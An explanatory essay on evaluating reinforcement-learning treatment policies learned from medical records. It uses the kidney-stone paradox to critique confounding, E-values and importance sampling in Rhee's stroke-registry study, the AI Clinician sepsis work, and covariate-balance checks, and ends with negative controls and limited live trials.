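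In the kidney-stone table, the subtraction reverses the ranking of the two treatments. Suppose the database contains stone size but the evaluation ignores it, so puncture leads by 4.6 points. Across both treatments, 88% of patients with small stones recovered, as did 72% of those with large ones. Given their mix of stone sizes, 76.0% of surgery patients should have recovered, and 78.0% did. For puncture patients, 84.5% should have recovered, and 82.6% did. Surgery is 2.0 points above its expected rate and puncture is 1.9 points below, so surgery leads by 3.9 points after the subtraction.

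The corrected estimate now has the right sign, but it understates surgery's true lead of 5.4 points. The predictions came from patients who had already been treated, so they include part of the treatment's effect, and subtracting them removes about 27% of surgery's advantage. By coincidence, 27% is also Rhee's upper estimate of how much of a real benefit the correction could have removed in the stroke data. Rhee therefore describes the correction as a diagnostic stress test, not an estimate of the causal effect.

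If the evaluation had already adjusted for stone size, the subtraction would have changed nothing, because it takes the same amount from a patient's reward under either treatment and so cancels in a comparison of treatments for similar patients. The large changes in the stroke study therefore suggest that FQE hadn't fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was in the records. One possible reason is that the state contained only 421 features and so left out information that the prediction model had.

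Other differences between the rewards may also have contributed. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the corrected three-month reward drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. The one-year results are a cleaner comparison because both rewards measure the outcome on the same scale, and the gain disappeared completely in those results. It is less clear why the error favoured the learned policy. That policy recommended anticoagulants more often than the doctors did, and patients who received them tended to have more severe strokes, which should have counted against the policy.

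### Why an E-value of 18.37 was misleading

An *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away an association. It is the smallest risk ratio that the confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the kidney-stone records, treatment failed in 22.0% of surgery patients and 17.4% of puncture patients, which gives a risk ratio of 1.26 and an E-value of 1.84. Large stones were 3.3 times as common among surgery patients as among puncture patients, and puncture failed 2.3 times as often on large stones as on small ones. Both ratios exceed the E-value, so a low E-value is a useful warning here.

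E-values concern confounders that are missing from the analysis. Rhee's result with the deterioration penalty had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong confounder of this kind could explain it. But severity was in the records, and the problem was how the reward and the evaluation handled it.

The E-value of 18.37 is also doubtful. There is no standard way to convert a difference in policy values into a risk ratio, so Rhee exponentiated the ratio of the gain to its standard error. That ratio measures how precisely the gain was estimated, not how large it was. An E-value of 18.37 implies a risk ratio of about 9.4, but the gain was only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale. With a less cautious standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high, but still treats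 18.37 as passing the check for unrecorded confounders, a conclusion it does not seem to support.

### Rhee's six-step checklist

Rhee turns the study into a checklist for clinical policies learned from records:

1. Score the policy with FQE. If the learner's own value estimates are at least twice as high, don't rely on them alone.
2. Calculate the effective sample size for importance sampling, and avoid that method if it is below 10% of the records.
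3. Calculate an E-value for unrecorded confounders.
4. Subtract baseline prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation.
5. Compare the result with methods from outside reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether results for subgroups are stable, and treat them as ideas for a trial.

The first two steps revealed serious problems in the stroke data. Across about 450 training runs, the learner's own estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from FQE. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, was about 94 patients out of 44,894. For the fifth step, Rhee compared patients with and without statins using separate outcome models, and removing prognosis reduced the apparent benefit by 75%. Rhee found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes from any of the treatments compared.

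The checklist comes from one registry and one author, an employee of the medical AI company JLK, and nobody has yet validated it on other data. Passing the first step is not evidence against confounding, since FQE produced the misleading +0.0101. The final result near zero may not generalize to other settings, because most of these patients already received the treatment that guidelines recommend, so a new policy had little to improve.

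### The AI Clinician

The best-known claim of this kind concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston to train a policy called the AI Clinician. It was trained to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors that would maximise 90-day survival. Every four hours, the policy assigned each patient to one of 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations.

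In separate validation data, patients had lower mortality when their doctors' doses matched the system's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* cites this as evidence that the system's dosing far exceeds what clinicians learn in a lifetime. The comparison doesn't show this, because doctors may have departed from the suggested doses most often when a patient was unusually ill in ways that the 750 states didn't capture.

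Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the evaluation. In most of their runs, importance sampling gave a policy of no drugs a higher score than the doctors' treatment. They used a smaller set of patients and their own model, so this wasn't an exact replication.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that when importance sampling scores the no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited in the same way because it recommended higher doses of vasopressors, on average, than the doctors gave. The higher doses show that the system hadn't simply learned to withhold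 drugs, but they don't rule out a milder version of the same bias, in which the patients whose treatment matched the policy were healthier than their recorded states suggested.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5%. A confounded model can pass this test too. For example, a model built from the four kidney-stone counts reproduces the doctors' overall cure rate exactly but ranks the treatments wrongly.

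The same reply stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing. According to *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, the team planned a trial in UK hospitals. Later studies examined how doctors respond to the system's advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) built an interactive tool around the system to study whether clinicians accept its recommendations, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested its dose suggestions on 24 patient scenarios. Such experiments can show whether the advice changes prescriptions, but not whether it helps patients live longer.

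### Covariate balance in long sequences

If propensity weights are correct, patients who received different treatments should have similar distributions of the recorded variables after weighting, a property called *covariate balance*. In the kidney-stone records, correct weights give both treatment groups 51% small stones. Weights from a propensity model that ignores stone size leave 25% in the surgery group and 77% in the puncture group, so a balance check that includes stone size would reveal the omission.

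Spear and colleagues reviewed studies of policies for sepsis and mechanical ventilation and found no such checks. They rebuilt the usual sepsis setup, which has 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps, and trained their own propensity models. They then compared recorded variables between patients who had received different sequences of doses.

On test data, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps, or eight hours. Considering only fluid doses, which reduced the options from 25 to five, extended the improvement to four steps. Beyond those points, the weights varied so much that they made balance worse. With 25 options, two steps allow 625 treatment sequences and three allow 15,625, so very few patients share a sequence.

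Spear and colleagues show that an artefact explains why clipping the weights, or dividing them by their sum, seemed to improve balance throughout. With clipping, for example, every weight in a long enough sequence reaches the ceiling, so the weights are all equal and the comparison is effectively unweighted again.

They conclude that existing studies either have a high risk of bias or need a better diagnostic for long sequences. Their results can't distinguish these possibilities, because noisy weights alone could make the check fail. They also used their own propensity models, so the failure isn't direct evidence of an error in any earlier team's calculations. But it means that importance sampling over 18 steps of sepsis care needs much more support than those studies provided.

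### From balance checks to a live trial

Balance checks are quick to run and worth doing first, since a failed check is a reason to distrust the weights, but they are the weakest of the tests described here. Spear and colleagues call them a test for hidden confounding, which seems too strong. If the propensities are correct given the recorded variables, weighting will balance those variables even when doctors also reacted to something unrecorded, so a check can pass despite hidden confounding.

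A negative control (an outcome that the action can't affect) is more informative, because it can reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose 30% of patients with large stones later develop a stone in the other kidney, compared with 10% of those with small stones, and neither treatment changes this risk. The records would then show new stones in 25% of surgery patients and 15% of puncture patients, which suggests that the groups differed before treatment. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the groups were comparable, because a confounder might affect recovery without affecting the other kidney.

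An analyst can test the outcome of interest directly by comparing the records with an existing randomised trial. The analyst applies the same method to the patients and treatments that the trial compared, then checks whether the two results agree within their margins of error. Both results must measure the same outcome. Rhee estimated that taking two antiplatelet drugs reduced deaths in the stroke registry, and called this consistent with two earlier trials. But those trials found fewer recurrent strokes, not fewer deaths, and the registry showed no significant fall in recurrent strokes. The same analysis associated anticoagulants with more recurrent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, which Rhee attributes to confounding. Agreement on one treatment wouldn't validate the results for the other treatments in the same data.

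The strongest test is a limited live trial that randomly assigns cases to the learned policy or to existing practice. It can begin with low-risk cases and stop early if the policy does worse. Only cases where the policy's treatment differs from the doctor's need random assignment. If the policy is to give everyone puncture, these are the patients whom doctors would send to surgery. Surgery cures 78.0% of them and puncture would cure 73.2%, so a trial with about 1,250 patients per treatment would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. These patients make up half of all arrivals, so the hospital would need about 5,000 arrivals, compared with about 9,000 if it randomised everyone.
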